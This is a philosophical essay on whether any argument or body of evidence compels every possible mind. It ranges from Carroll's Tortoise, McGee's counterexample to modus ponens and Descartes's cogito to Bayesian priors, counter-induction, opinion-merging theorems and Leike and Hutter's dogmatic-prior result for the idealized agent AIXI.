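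A false belief can even help a mind function. If a monk's order expels anyone who believes that the earth goes round the sun, he may get more of what he wants by never finding the astronomers convincing. He could ignore one such argument much more easily than he could ignore modus ponens everywhere, since he needs some reliable pattern of inference for everyday tasks such as finding food.

Both tests exclude the loudspeaker without settling the question by definition. But a mind that rejects only Euclid's proof passes them easily, because it reaches true conclusions about thousands of other subjects and can do everyday tasks such as making tea. A defender could raise the standard so that a single stubborn error meant failure, but then the Capgras patient would not have a mind, and neither would most of the people who got the Linda problem wrong and stuck to their answer.

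## Whether rules of logic compel anyone who understands them

We can more easily imagine a mind that rejects Euclid's whole proof that there are infinitely many primes than one that rejects the single step from "it is raining and it is cold" to "it is raining". If someone accepted the premise and rejected the conclusion, we would wonder whether they knew what "and" meant. Perhaps understanding a logical word always involves being ready to make certain inferences with it. In that case, a few short arguments would compel every mind that understood them, at least when it was awake and paying attention.

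### The Tortoise's notebook

The classic story about someone who refuses such a step is Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, which appeared in the journal Mind in 1895. Achilles has caught up with the Tortoise, although a famous ancient argument says he never could, and is sitting on its back. The Tortoise offers him another race-course. Most people think they can finish it in two or three steps, but it really consists of infinitely many distances, each longer than the last. The course turns out to be the argument about a triangle that Yudkowsky borrowed from this story, and the Tortoise labels its parts:

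- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise imagines a reader who accepts A and B but not the statement "If A and B are true, Z must be true." Achilles agrees that this reader is not logically required to accept Z. The Tortoise then asks Achilles to treat it as that reader and force it to accept Z.

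Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept the missing hypothetical, which they call C. The Tortoise agrees, provided that Achilles writes C in his notebook. Achilles then says that anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z. The Tortoise replies that this is another hypothetical, D, and that somebody might accept A, B and C without accepting D. Achilles thinks such a person would be phenomenally obtuse, but he admits that this is possible and writes down D as well.

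The Tortoise accepts D too, then asks what would happen if it still refused to accept Z. Achilles replies that "Logic would take you by the throat" and force it to accept Z. The Tortoise has him write this in the notebook as E. When the narrator returns some months later, the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

Calling the hypotheticals H₁ (which is C), H₂ (which is D) and so on, each one after the first has the form

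Hₙ₊₁ = "If A and B and H₁ and … and Hₙ are true, Z must be true."

In Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", Achilles keeps adding premises, each one clause longer than the last. The Tortoise accepts them all but never draws the conclusion. Accepting a rule as a premise is therefore not the same as following it. Formal logic keeps rules separate from axioms for a similar reason. Without rules, you could prove nothing except the axioms, however many you had.

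Achilles makes his mistake before he writes anything down, when he agrees that a reader who doubts C need not accept Z. If Z follows from A and B, anyone who believes A and B is already committed to Z, even if they doubt C, so adding C doesn't make the argument more valid. If Achilles had said this, he would have been right, but the Tortoise could still have refused to believe Z.

Nothing in the dialogue suggests that modus ponens is invalid. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, Hallquist instead calls the dialogue a brilliant illustration of the point that some possible minds reject the rule. The Tortoise is a poor example of such a mind, because it refuses one inference while making many others of the same kind, without which it could not have argued with Achilles for months. Towards the end, for example, it infers that writing E down is a necessary step, because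 it needn't grant Z until it has granted E.

Abeles and Moktefi (2017), introducing a volume on Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, write that philosophers have not agreed on a solution to its puzzle in over 120 years, and that many scholars doubt Carroll had a specific purpose. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give a modern account of inference that fits the story well. They hold that inference is, at its core, a transition between thoughts, guided by rules built into the architecture of the thinker's mind. Such a rule works without being one of the thinker's beliefs, so nobody has to write it down as a premise first.

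### What it takes to understand "and"

If the Tortoise sincerely refused every inference of this kind, we might conclude that it didn't understand the word "if". The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke developed this idea into a theory of what having a concept involves. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), he says that to have the concept *and*, a thinker must find three kinds of step compelling:

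- from P and Q, taken separately, to "P and Q"
- from "P and Q" to P
- from "P and Q" to Q

The thinker must find these steps *primitively* compelling because they have these forms. A step is primitively compelling if the thinker doesn't need to derive it from anything else or check it against anything. This prevents Carroll's regress from starting. For example, a woman who hears that it is raining and cold takes an umbrella without first consulting a principle about "and".

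Peacocke's theory is about what moves a thinker, so it bears on compulsion in the dispositional sense. If he is right, the argument "P and Q, so P" compels every mind that has the concept *and*. This is much less than Yudkowsky's opponents wanted, because a mind might lack the concept. The theory also doesn't imply that long proofs persuade everyone who understands each step, since a listener may find every step irresistible and still forget the beginning of the proof before reaching the end.

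Paul Boghossian uses a similar idea to answer a different question, that of why we are entitled to draw conclusions by modus ponens at all. In *Blind Reasoning*, a two-part paper by Boghossian and Williamson (2003), he describes looking for a concert. He reads in the schedule that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall. He sees on the calendar that today is the 20th, and concludes that she is playing.

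The validity of his inference isn't enough to explain why it is proper. Suppose someone learns only that x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers and that n is greater than 2, and immediately infers that

xⁿ + yⁿ ≠ zⁿ.

This inference never leads from truth to falsehood, as Andrew Wiles showed when he proved Fermat's last theorem. But a schoolboy who had never heard of the proof would not be justified in drawing the conclusion.

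Boghossian argues that requiring the thinker also to be able to know, by reflection, that the premises support the conclusion leads in a circle. Suppose the thinker knows that every inference by modus ponens is valid. To apply this knowledge to the inference about the concert, he has to reason, "If this inference is by modus ponens, it is valid. It is by modus ponens. So it is valid." He has then used modus ponens to justify using modus ponens.

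He concludes that some inferences must be "blind but blameless", meaning that we can make them properly without being able to say anything in their favour. He thinks modus ponens qualifies because you can't have the concept *if* without being disposed to infer this way. You can't be blamed for not checking the rule before you started using it, because until then you couldn't have had any thought containing "if".

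### Words that bring bad inferences with them

This reasoning would excuse bad inferences if it applied to every concept. The logician Arthur Prior invented a word, "tonk", with two rules: from A, you may infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B", you may infer B. Starting from "snow is white", you can infer "snow is white tonk there are only seven primes", and from that, that there are only seven primes. The same two steps lead from any statement to any other, so if understanding "tonk" required accepting both rules, anyone who understood it would have to be ready to believe anything.

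Michael Dummett's example was "boche", an old term of abuse for Germans. On his account, anyone who has the concept is willing to infer that a German is boche, and that someone who is boche is cruel. Peacocke responds to such cases by requiring that the rules for a genuine concept never lead from truth to falsehood, which would mean that neither "boche" nor "tonk" expresses one. Boghossian agrees about "tonk", because nobody could follow its rules and still have anything we would recognise as beliefs. But he finds it hard to believe that racists who use words like "boche" fail to express complete thoughts.

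Boghossian therefore prefers to call some concepts defective. A concept is defective if you can't have it without believing the theory behind it, even though a more cautious version is available. The physicists' concept *neutrino* isn't defective, because using it requires you to accept only that if something fits the theory, it is a neutrino. That lets people ask whether there are any neutrinos. The concept *if* has no such cautious version, since you would need "if" to state it. He thinks this is why *if* can entitle us to an inference and *boche* can't.

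Even if this repairs his theory of entitlement, it still relies on the assumption that having a concept requires being willing to make certain inferences. That assumption looks doubtful for "boche". A historian can understand the word in a soldier's letter, and know which inferences the soldier would make from it, without being willing to infer that any German is cruel. If she understands the word without having the concept, then a mind could also understand an argument and still lack the concepts that would make it compelling.

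In *What is inference?* (2012), Boghossian says that a correct understanding of inference threatens to undermine his own earlier account of concepts. Schechter and Enoch, in *Meaning and Justification*, argue that facts about meaning or concepts can't be the fundamental reason we are justified in using modus ponens. Their argument is about justification, though, so someone could accept it and still think that anyone who understands "if" will make the inference.

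### Peter, Stephen and the vixens

Timothy Williamson, who wrote the other half of *Blind Reasoning*, denies that understanding guarantees even this. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), he considers a sentence that seems impossible to reject, "Every vixen is a vixen" (a vixen is a female fox). He attacks the claim, as stated in the philosophy seminar handout *Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011), that necessarily, anyone who understands the sentence assents to it. Williamson describes two men who understand the sentence but don't assent to it.

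Peter believes that "Every F is a G" is true only if there is at least one F. He also believes a conspiracy theory that there are no foxes. If there are no foxes, there are no vixens, so he concludes that "Every vixen is a vixen" is false.

Stephen has a theory about vague words. He thinks that a borderline vixen, such as an animal halfway between a fox and some ancestor of foxes, makes the sentence "this is a vixen" neither true nor false. Suppose he gives truth the value 1, falsehood the value 0 and borderline cases the value ½. On one well-known scheme, "if p then q" has the larger of the two values 1 − p and q. For the borderline animal, "if this is a vixen, then this is a vixen" gets

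max(1 − ½, ½) = ½.

A statement about everything is only as true as its least true instance, so "Every vixen is a vixen" is at most half true, and Stephen doesn't assent to it.

Williamson argues that both men still mean by "every" what other English speakers mean. He asks us to imagine that they are native speakers who have published articles on the logic of "every" and insist on using the word in its ordinary sense. Other people can discuss trains and dinner with them without noticing anything odd. If a mistaken theory about a word were enough to change its meaning, two philosophers who disagreed about "every" would be talking about different things, and neither could be wrong about what the other meant. Davidson's principle of charity doesn't imply that the men have changed the word's meaning either, since it allows for isolated errors like these.

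### A logician who rejected modus ponens

Peter and Stephen are imaginary, but Vann McGee is a distinguished logician who has argued in print that modus ponens sometimes fails. McGee (1985), in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, uses the American presidential election of 1980. The polls put Ronald Reagan, a Republican, far ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. Someone who had seen the polls could reason as follows:

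1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.
3. So if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

McGee thinks the polls gave people good reason to believe both premises but not the conclusion. Suppose they justified giving Reagan a 90% chance, Carter 9% and Anderson 1%. The first premise is certain, because those were the only two Republicans in the race. The chance of a Republican winning is 91%. But if we suppose that Reagan doesn't win, Anderson's chance is only

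1 / (9 + 1) = 10%.

In another of his examples, he sees a large creature struggling in a distant fisherman's net. If it is a fish, then if it has lungs, it is a lungfish. He believes it is a fish, but he doesn't believe that if it has lungs, it is a lungfish, because a creature with lungs is more likely to be a porpoise.

One reply is that "if" means what logicians call the *material conditional*, on which "if P, then Q" is true unless P is true and Q is false. On this reading, the conclusion about the election means only that Reagan or Anderson will win, which has a 91% chance. McGee grants that his examples don't threaten modus ponens for the material conditional, but he denies that English speakers use "if" this way. Nobody who had seen the polls would have agreed that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would.

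Another reply comes from McGee's own paper. English speakers treat "if P, then if Q, then R" as interchangeable with "if P and Q, then R". We could therefore read his first premise as "if a Republican wins and Reagan doesn't, Anderson will". This is certainly true, but the argument that combines it with "a Republican will win" no longer has the form of modus ponens, so it isn't a counterexample to the rule. *Revisiting McGee's Counterexample to Modus Ponens* (Lo Guercio and Rubin, 2024) argues that our intuitions about the example are distorted by two features of how we use and interpret such sentences, neither of which has to do with validity.

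These replies may save modus ponens, but they don't show that McGee fails to understand "if". He considered an argument of that form, accepted the premises and rejected the conclusion. Even his critics take him to be talking about the ordinary English word, so if he is wrong, he is a competent speaker who has made a mistake about logic.

He still thinks there is every reason to trust modus ponens when the conditionals contain no further conditionals, as in "if the shop is open, the light is on". A defender could rely only on these simple cases, although other theorists might reject even some of them. Suppose a man believes that a million grains of sand make a heap. He also believes, for every number of grains above one, that if that many make a heap, one fewer does too. He can infer that a single grain makes a heap by using modus ponens 999,999 times. Most people who see this reject one of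 the premises, but he could accept them all and reject modus ponens instead.

Even Peacocke's step from "P and Q" to P has had a critic. In 1930 the American logician Everett Nelson, who almost certainly knew what "and" meant, denied that "P and Q" always entails P. He argued that Q may be irrelevant to P, in which case P alone entails P.

### The pull that dissenters may feel

Nelson presumably took an umbrella when somebody told him that it was raining and cold. One could therefore defend the link between understanding and inference by saying that dissenters are disposed to make the inference but override the disposition. They would be like someone viewing an optical illusion, to whom one line still looks longer than the other even though he has measured them and believes they are equal.

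*Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* distinguishes two versions of this defence, one of which holds that the disposition belongs to the person as a whole. Williamson's cases already count against this version, since we can imagine that nothing anyone says or does will make Peter or Stephen assent. Calling Peter's theory a mask doesn't help if he holds it for life, because the theory is then as much a part of him as the little grey man is of Yudkowsky's imagined mind.

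On the other version, the disposition belongs to some mechanism inside the person, below the level of conscious belief. According to the handout, this makes assumptions about human reasoning that are probably false. A defender could cite Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's view that rules of inference belong to the mind's architecture. But as the handout also points out, even a true account of how humans reason would not show what every possible thinker who understands the sentence must be like. An engineer might build a machine that uses "every" as competently as we do but works differently.

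Either version would at best show that everyone who understands an argument feels some pull towards its conclusion. Someone who feels that pull but distrusts it, and still disbelieves the conclusion, has not been compelled by the argument.

The connection between understanding and inference could also be looser. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* distinguishes strict links, on which you understand something if and only if you assent to a particular truth, from other ways of connecting understanding with knowledge. For example, to understand "every", you might have to make most of the usual inferences with it, but no particular one. This is plausible, but like Cherniak's similar condition on believers, it doesn't imply that there is any single argument every competent speaker must accept.

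### Thoughts that are true whenever anyone thinks them

René Descartes wanted to find a belief he could not doubt, and in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) he settled on "I think, therefore I am". In the *Meditations* (1641), he imagined a deceiver powerful enough to fool him about almost everything, including arithmetic. But the deceiver could not fool him about his own existence, because he must exist to be fooled.

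If we treat "I think, therefore I am" as an argument, the Tortoise can resist it the same way he resists Euclid's. He could accept "I think" and ask Achilles to write down "if I think, I am" as another premise. The version in the *Meditations* avoids this because it needs no inference. Descartes says there that "I exist" is true whenever he puts it forward or conceives it.

The American philosopher Tyler Burge found other thoughts of this kind. One example in his "Individualism and Self-Knowledge" (1988) is "I am thinking that writing requires concentration". You can't think this without thinking that writing requires concentration, so thinking it makes it true. Burge calls such thoughts *self-verifying*. They can be about trivial things, and most of them would have been false if you had been thinking about something else.

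A thought is self-verifying if it is true whenever any mind thinks it. This doesn't mean that everyone who hears the thought must believe it.

Suppose a philosopher holds that there are no thoughts, only brain processes that a future science will describe in other terms. He considers Burge's example and rejects it. If Burge is right, the example is true while the philosopher considers it, but he still doesn't believe it.

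The American philosopher Peter Unger disputed Descartes's own example in a 1979 essay called "I Do Not Exist." He reasoned that if he existed, he consisted of a large but finite number of cells, and that carefully removing one cell would never end his existence. Repeating this step would leave him existing with no cells at all, which is absurd, so he concluded that he had never existed.

Unger's conclusion that he does not exist could have been true, since his parents might never have met, so it isn't a contradiction in the way that "it is raining and it is not raining" is. It seems to refute itself because he is the one thinking it, much as a man seems to refute himself by shouting that he is making no noise. To derive a contradiction, we have to add that he is thinking and that whatever thinks exists, and a determined opponent can deny one of these. The eighteenth-century German physicist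 Georg Lichtenberg suggested saying "it thinks" in the way we say "it is raining", without assuming that anyone is doing the thinking.

Hearing Descartes say "I exist" is also different from thinking it yourself. He tells you that Descartes exists, which you could doubt if you suspected that you were dreaming. To get a thought that can't be false, you have to use "I" for yourself, and a mind with no concept of itself couldn't do that. Some patients with Cotard's delusion, a rare psychiatric condition, have that concept but still insist that they are dead or don't exist, and reciting Descartes to them may well not change their minds.

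## Whether evidence brings all reasoners to agreement

After twenty heads in a row, the two friends who gave the two-headed coin priors of 1/2 and 1/100 would both be more than 99.9% sure that the coin has two heads. Their agreement doesn't show that enough shared evidence would bring together any two reasoners who obey Bayes's rule. If it would, a long list of observations might persuade every such mind, even though no short proof does.

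### Opposite lessons from the same barrel

Clara and Hugo watch somebody draw balls from a barrel without putting them back. Four of the first five are red and one is white, and they wonder what color the sixth will be.

Clara supposes that whoever filled the barrel had some fixed chance of putting in a red ball each time, and she considers every value of that chance between 0 and 1 equally likely. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found the rule that follows from this prior. After r red and w white balls, the probability that the next is red is (r + 1)/(r + w + 2). Clara's answer is therefore

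(4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 5/7.

Hugo is certain that the barrel began with six red and six white balls. Two of the seven remaining balls are therefore red, so he answers 2/7. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky uses the two reasoners' answers to show that Bayes's rule does not determine what to expect. He does not say what the second reasoner believes about the barrel, but Hugo's certainty is one belief that would produce 2/7.

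Clara and Hugo had different priors, even though both gave red a probability of 1/2 before the first draw. In *Inductive Bias*, Yudkowsky explains that a reasoner's prior covers whole sequences of observations. Clara gave two reds in a row a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, while Hugo gave it 1/2 × 5/11, or about 23%. Before anyone opened the barrel, their priors already determined how each of them would respond to every possible draw.

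Mina, who is also watching, believes that a monkey filled the barrel and chose red with probability 1/4 each time, regardless of its other choices. Her probability for red after the five draws is

((1/4)⁵ × 3/4) / ((1/4)⁴ × 3/4) = 1/4,

exactly what it was at the start. Yudkowsky says that such a prior has maximum entropy, roughly meaning that it contains no structure to learn from. A reader in *[SEQ RERUN] Inductive Bias* objected that the monkey's prior isn't maximum entropy at all. The objection seems right, but it doesn't help Mina. She can't learn because she is certain both of the monkey's habits and that each ball is independent of the rest.

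Somebody less certain could learn from the draws. Suppose a fourth person starts by giving each of the three stories a probability of 1/3. The observed sequence had a probability of 1/30 on Clara's story, 1/44 on Hugo's and 3/1024 on Mina's. After seeing it, she gives Mina's monkey story a probability of only about 5% and puts the chance of another red at about 53%. More draws would help her further, but only because she gave all three stories some probability at the start.

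### Minds that expect the opposite

After drawing each red ball, Hugo thinks another is less likely because he believes the barrel is running out of red balls. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to the sun. Someone who was certain that each sunrise depends on drawing a slip marked "yes" from a barrel with a limited supply of "yes" slips would become a little less confident of the next sunrise after every dawn.

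Yudkowsky also imagines minds that reason like this about everything, so the more often something has happened, the less they expect it to happen again. A simple *counter-inductive* mind swaps the colours in Laplace's rule and gives red a probability of (w + 1)/(r + w + 2). After four reds and a white, it agrees with Hugo, but their predictions soon diverge.

| Probability that the next ball is red | At the start | After 4 red, 1 white | After 6 red, 0 white |
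|---|---|---|---|
| Clara (Laplace's rule) | 1/2 | 5/7 | 7/8 |
| Hugo (six of each colour) | 1/2 | 2/7 | 0 |
| Mina (the monkey) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Counter-inductive mind | 1/2 | 2/7 | 1/8 |

The counter-inductive mind obeys the laws of probability. Any rule that gives a probability for the next ball after every possible history amounts to a prior, because multiplying those probabilities gives a probability for every sequence. But seeing the same evidence can make this mind and Clara disagree more. After 98 reds in a row from a barrel holding many more balls, Clara gives another red a probability of 99/100, and the counter-inductive mind gives it 1/100.

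A mind that expects whatever has happened many times not to happen again would have a terrible record of prediction. Yudkowsky imagines asking such beings why they keep using priors that never seem to work, and they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!" This is a good answer by their own rule, which implies that a method that has failed many times will probably succeed next time. We also defend induction by applying it to its own record, when we say that it has usually worked and so will probably go on working.

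One could look for a flaw in the counter-inductive prior itself rather than in its record. Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem that comes close to providing one, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) uses it in a theory of prediction. Suppose a reasoner thinks that the draws could go on forever and that their order doesn't affect their probability. De Finetti showed that this reasoner must treat the draws as if red had some fixed but unknown chance θ. The probability of a second red after a first is then the average of θ² divided by the average of θ. This can't be less than the average of θ, which was the probability of the first red, because a variance can't be negative. So nobody who meets these two conditions expects red less after seeing it.

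Hugo doesn't meet the conditions of de Finetti's theorem, because his barrel will run out. The counter-inductive mind doesn't either, because its probabilities depend on the order of the balls. It gives red-red-white a probability of 1/8 and red-white-red a probability of 1/6. Most of us would find this bizarre for balls in a barrel, but it isn't inconsistent, so the theorem gives the counter-inductive mind no reason to change.

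### When opinions merge

Some priors make learning impossible in a simpler way. Bayes's rule sets the new probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E at

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

If P(H) is zero, the result is zero for any evidence that had some chance of turning up. Someone who gives the two-headed coin one chance in a million will think it slightly more likely than not after twenty heads, because each head doubles the odds, but someone who gives it no chance will attribute even a billion heads to luck. Hugo would have a different problem if a seventh red ball came out. He gave that a probability of zero, so he would have to divide by zero to apply Bayes's rule and could not get a new probability from it.

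In 1962 the American statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that opinions come together if neither reasoner rules out what the other thinks possible. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, state the condition precisely. One reasoner's probabilities ν are *absolutely continuous* with respect to another's, μ, if every event A that has probability zero for μ also has probability zero for ν:

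μ(A) = 0 implies ν(A) = 0.

When this holds, the first reasoner is certain that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event will shrink towards zero as both see more of the same data. If the condition also holds the other way round, both reasoners are certain of this. The theorem does not specify how long it will take.

The condition requires more than agreement about which finite runs of colours are possible. Suppose the barrel never runs out. Clara and the counter-inductive mind both give some probability to every finite run, so neither rules one out as Hugo rules out a seventh red ball. But the counter-inductive mind is certain that the proportion of reds will settle at exactly one half. Clara spreads her belief evenly over infinitely many proportions, so she gives each exact proportion, including one half, a probability of zero. Each therefore rules out something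 that the other doesn't, and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

Clara and Mina can come to agree about the next ball but not about the whole series. If a quarter of the balls come out red, Clara's probability that the next ball is red will approach 1/4, which has been Mina's probability all along. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer call agreement about the next observation *weak merging*. But Mina is certain that the proportion of red balls over the whole endless series is exactly 1/4, and Clara will always give that claim probability zero.

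Huttegger and colleagues argue that results like these answer the worry that science is arbitrary because scientists start from different priors. They add that their own versions of the condition are substantive, because they require reasoners to share some basic assumptions about the process they are observing. This is a reasonable answer for scientists, who usually share such assumptions, but a counter-inductive mind does not share them.

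### Agreement through conversation

The Israeli mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that, under certain conditions, people must agree even if they have seen different evidence. As *Explainable Belief Harmonization under Dynamic Epistemic Partitions* (2026) summarises the theorem, Bayesian agents with a common prior can't agree to disagree once their posteriors are common knowledge. A *posterior* is the probability an agent assigns after taking the evidence into account. Something is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on indefinitely.

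For example, a dealer draws one of four equally likely cards, numbered 1 to 4, and asks Anna and Ben how probable it is that the card is the 1 or the 4. Anna learns only whether the card is in the lower pair (1 or 2) or the upper pair (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is the 4. Each knows what kind of clue the other has. The card is the 1.

Anna says 1/2. Ben knows that the card is 1, 2 or 3, so he says 1/3. Anna can infer from his answer that the card isn't the 4, but she already knew that, so she repeats 1/2. Ben can now work out that the card isn't the 3, because if it were, Anna would have changed her answer to 0 after hearing his. Only 1 and 2 are left, so he changes his answer to 1/2, and they agree without having told each other their clues.

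John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis studied exchanges in which people keep announcing their probabilities until they agree. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) shows that if each person comes to know the other's posterior only approximately, their posteriors still end up approximately equal.

The common prior is harder to do without. Suppose Ben had started by thinking that the 2 was twice as likely as the 1. Once both of them know that the card is one of these two, Anna gives the 1 a probability of 1/2 and Ben gives it 1/3. Even if they fully understand each other and keep repeating these numbers, neither has any reason to change their estimate.

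Bayes's rule does not require people to share a prior, and their opinions sometimes show that they never did. Learning by Bayes's rule eliminates some possibilities and rescales the probabilities of the rest, keeping the ratios between them the same. If Anna thinks outcomes 1 and 2 are equally likely while Ben thinks 2 is twice as likely as 1, no single prior could have led to both opinions. Philosophers call a starting distribution that represents someone's standards of evidence an *ur-prior*. *Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors* (2025) studies when several people's opinions could come from one ur-prior, and when comparing them two at a time is enough to tell.

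Comparing opinions two at a time doesn't always show whether a whole group could have started from a shared prior. Suppose one person has narrowed the suspects in a burglary to the butler and the cook, and thinks the cook twice as likely. A second has narrowed them to the cook and the gardener, and thinks the gardener twice as likely. A third has narrowed them to the gardener and the butler, and thinks the butler twice as likely. Any two of these opinions could have come from a shared prior, but all three could not, because that prior would have to make the cook more likely than the butler, the gardener more likely than the cook, and the butler more likely than the gardener.

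### An agent that is afraid to find out

A prior that ruled out as little as possible would avoid many of these problems. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed one in 1964. It covers every hypothesis that a computer could express, and gives each hypothesis ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Hypotheses with shorter programs get more weight, but *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that every hypothesis consistent with the observations keeps some. Solomonoff later proved that if a computable process produces the data, his prior's predictions for the next observation will almost certainly converge to the right probabilities.

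The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or in this theory on the choice of a *universal machine*, an idealised computer that can imitate all the others. *Realism about the external world* (2026) gives the usual reason for not worrying about this. If M_U and M_V are the priors for two universal machines, there are positive constants c and C such that

c × M_U(x) ≤ M_V(x) ≤ C × M_U(x)

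for every string of data x. Neither prior can therefore rule out what the other allows. The constants may be enormous, though. If one machine needs a thousand extra bits to imitate the other, the guaranteed factor between the two priors is 2^1000, or about 10^301.

For an agent that must both predict and act, the choice of machine can matter forever. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI uses a prior like Solomonoff's over all computable environments. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected future reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

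Their theorem concerns a *policy* π, a rule that says what to do after every possible history. Take any computable policy π, any universal prior ξ and any number ε greater than zero. There is then another universal prior, ξ′, under which the next action of π is the only optimal one whenever two conditions hold:

- the agent has followed π so far
- the expected future reward from continuing with π, by the original prior ξ, is greater than ε.

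The proof constructs an environment, ν, that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, it gets no reward for the rest of time, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. The new prior is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to every observation, so their relative weights never change. Rescaled to sum to 1, these weights are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. Deviating yields nothing if ν is right and at most 1 if ξ is right, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The expected value of continuing with π is greater than ε.

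Suppose the agent has two levers. The left one gives a reward of 0.1 per pull, the right one would give 1, and π is to pull the left one forever. With ε at 0.01, the agent values continuing at 0.1 and switching at no more than 0.0099. It never pulls the right lever, so it never learns that its belief about hell is false. A film of other agents getting high rewards from the right lever wouldn't help, because the hell hypothesis predicts the same film. A brilliant argument for switching wouldn't help either, because it reaches the agent as one more observation. The agent could abandon π only under the theorem's second condition, if something convinced it that the left lever would soon give almost no reward, so that it had little to lose by switching.

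This agent isn't closed-minded in the way Hugo is, because it gives every computable environment a positive probability. It also learns to predict the results of its own actions correctly. Two agents with different universal priors could still disagree forever about the right lever, even if they came to agree completely about the left one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the theorem to any Bayesian mixture over the same class of environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still cites this *dogmatic prior* as a notable example of how a universal prior can go wrong.

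One remedy is to make the agent explore. Leike and Hutter describe a modified agent, BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible in any computable environment, whichever universal machine it uses. But it has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If hell is real, exploring is the wrong thing to do. Dogmatic priors do no lasting harm in some environments where every mistake can be undone, but an agent that believes exploring could lead to hell does not believe it is in such an environment.

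### Ruling out bad priors

Most people would say that a prior like this is contrived and that a reasonable mind should prefer simpler hypotheses. Consistency alone gives this principle, *Occam's razor*, a little support. There are infinitely many hypotheses but only finitely many with programs below any given length, so their probabilities must eventually shrink towards zero as the programs get longer. A consistent mind therefore cannot prefer complexity without limit, but it could still prefer programs of a million bits to anything shorter, because its probabilities could still sum to one.

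Simplicity doesn't clearly exclude the dogmatic prior either. One could require that a machine and some standard machine each be able to imitate the other with little extra code. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, the dogmatic machine with ε at 1/100 needs only seven extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends mainly on the length of π, which is short for a policy like "always pull the left lever". The requirement also depends on a choice of standard machine, which was the original problem. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily they imitate one another, but proved that the average he was looking for doesn't exist.

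*From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes the more favourable view that Solomonoff's prior is not arbitrary because it has a mathematical motivation from first principles. That is fair for the general form of the prior, but those principles don't determine which universal machine to use. Young proposes starting with a *hyperprior*, which spreads probability over all universal machines, and updating it on the data. As the data grow, the method's average error beyond that of a predictor that knows the true source falls to zero. Yet Young acknowledges that the method depends on the hyperprior just as Solomonoff's depends on the machine, and proves that the two methods yield exactly the same class of priors. His results also concern prediction rather than action, so they give a frightened agent no reason to try the other lever.

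Past success seems a better test, since Clara's methods have a much better record than the counter-inductive mind's. But inferring that they will keep working requires induction, which the counter-inductive mind rejects. Yudkowsky admits that his own reasoning goes in a loop here. He expects the future to resemble the past because that rule has usually worked, and he thinks natural selection would quickly have eliminated brains with counter-inductive priors. This explains why we don't meet such minds, but the evidence for natural selection is itself inductive.

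He denies that this loop is as bad as ordinary circular reasoning. A sheet of paper might read, "Everything on this sheet is true. The mass of a helium atom is 20 grams." Even someone who believed it could not explain how the paper came to match the facts. We can explain how our brains came to do so, because ancestors who badly misjudged their surroundings tended to die. Yudkowsky thinks the important thing is to keep questioning every principle, including this one, with the mind one has.

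People do change their minds this way. Yudkowsky points out that believers who lose their faith notice, while still believing, that their prayers go unanswered. They don't first set aside all their beliefs and judge religion from outside. Noticing this changes their minds because they already expected prayers to be answered and count the failure against their faith. A counter-inductive mind that examined itself as honestly would take its long record of failure as a reason to expect success. Yudkowsky's advice is sound for minds whose standards are roughly correct, but it gives other minds no way to find out that their standards are wrong.

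Evidence alone cannot bring all reasoners to agreement, because the imaginary student who assumes nothing could not learn from it. Assumptions connect one observation to the next. In the comments on *Inductive Bias*, Yudkowsky compares the prior to a camera and the evidence to light. Nearly all the detail in a photograph comes from the light, but light falling on a rock produces no photograph. One reader correctly objected that seeing a white swan teaches you that at least one swan is white, whatever your prior, but predicting the next swan's color still requires assumptions.

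Trying to be neutral doesn't avoid the choice of prior either. For three draws from a barrel, one seemingly neutral prior treats all eight sequences of colours as equally likely. Another, which is Clara's, treats all four possible numbers of reds, from none to three, as equally likely. After two reds, the probability of a third is still 1/2 under the first prior, so the draws have made no difference, but it is 3/4 under Clara's.

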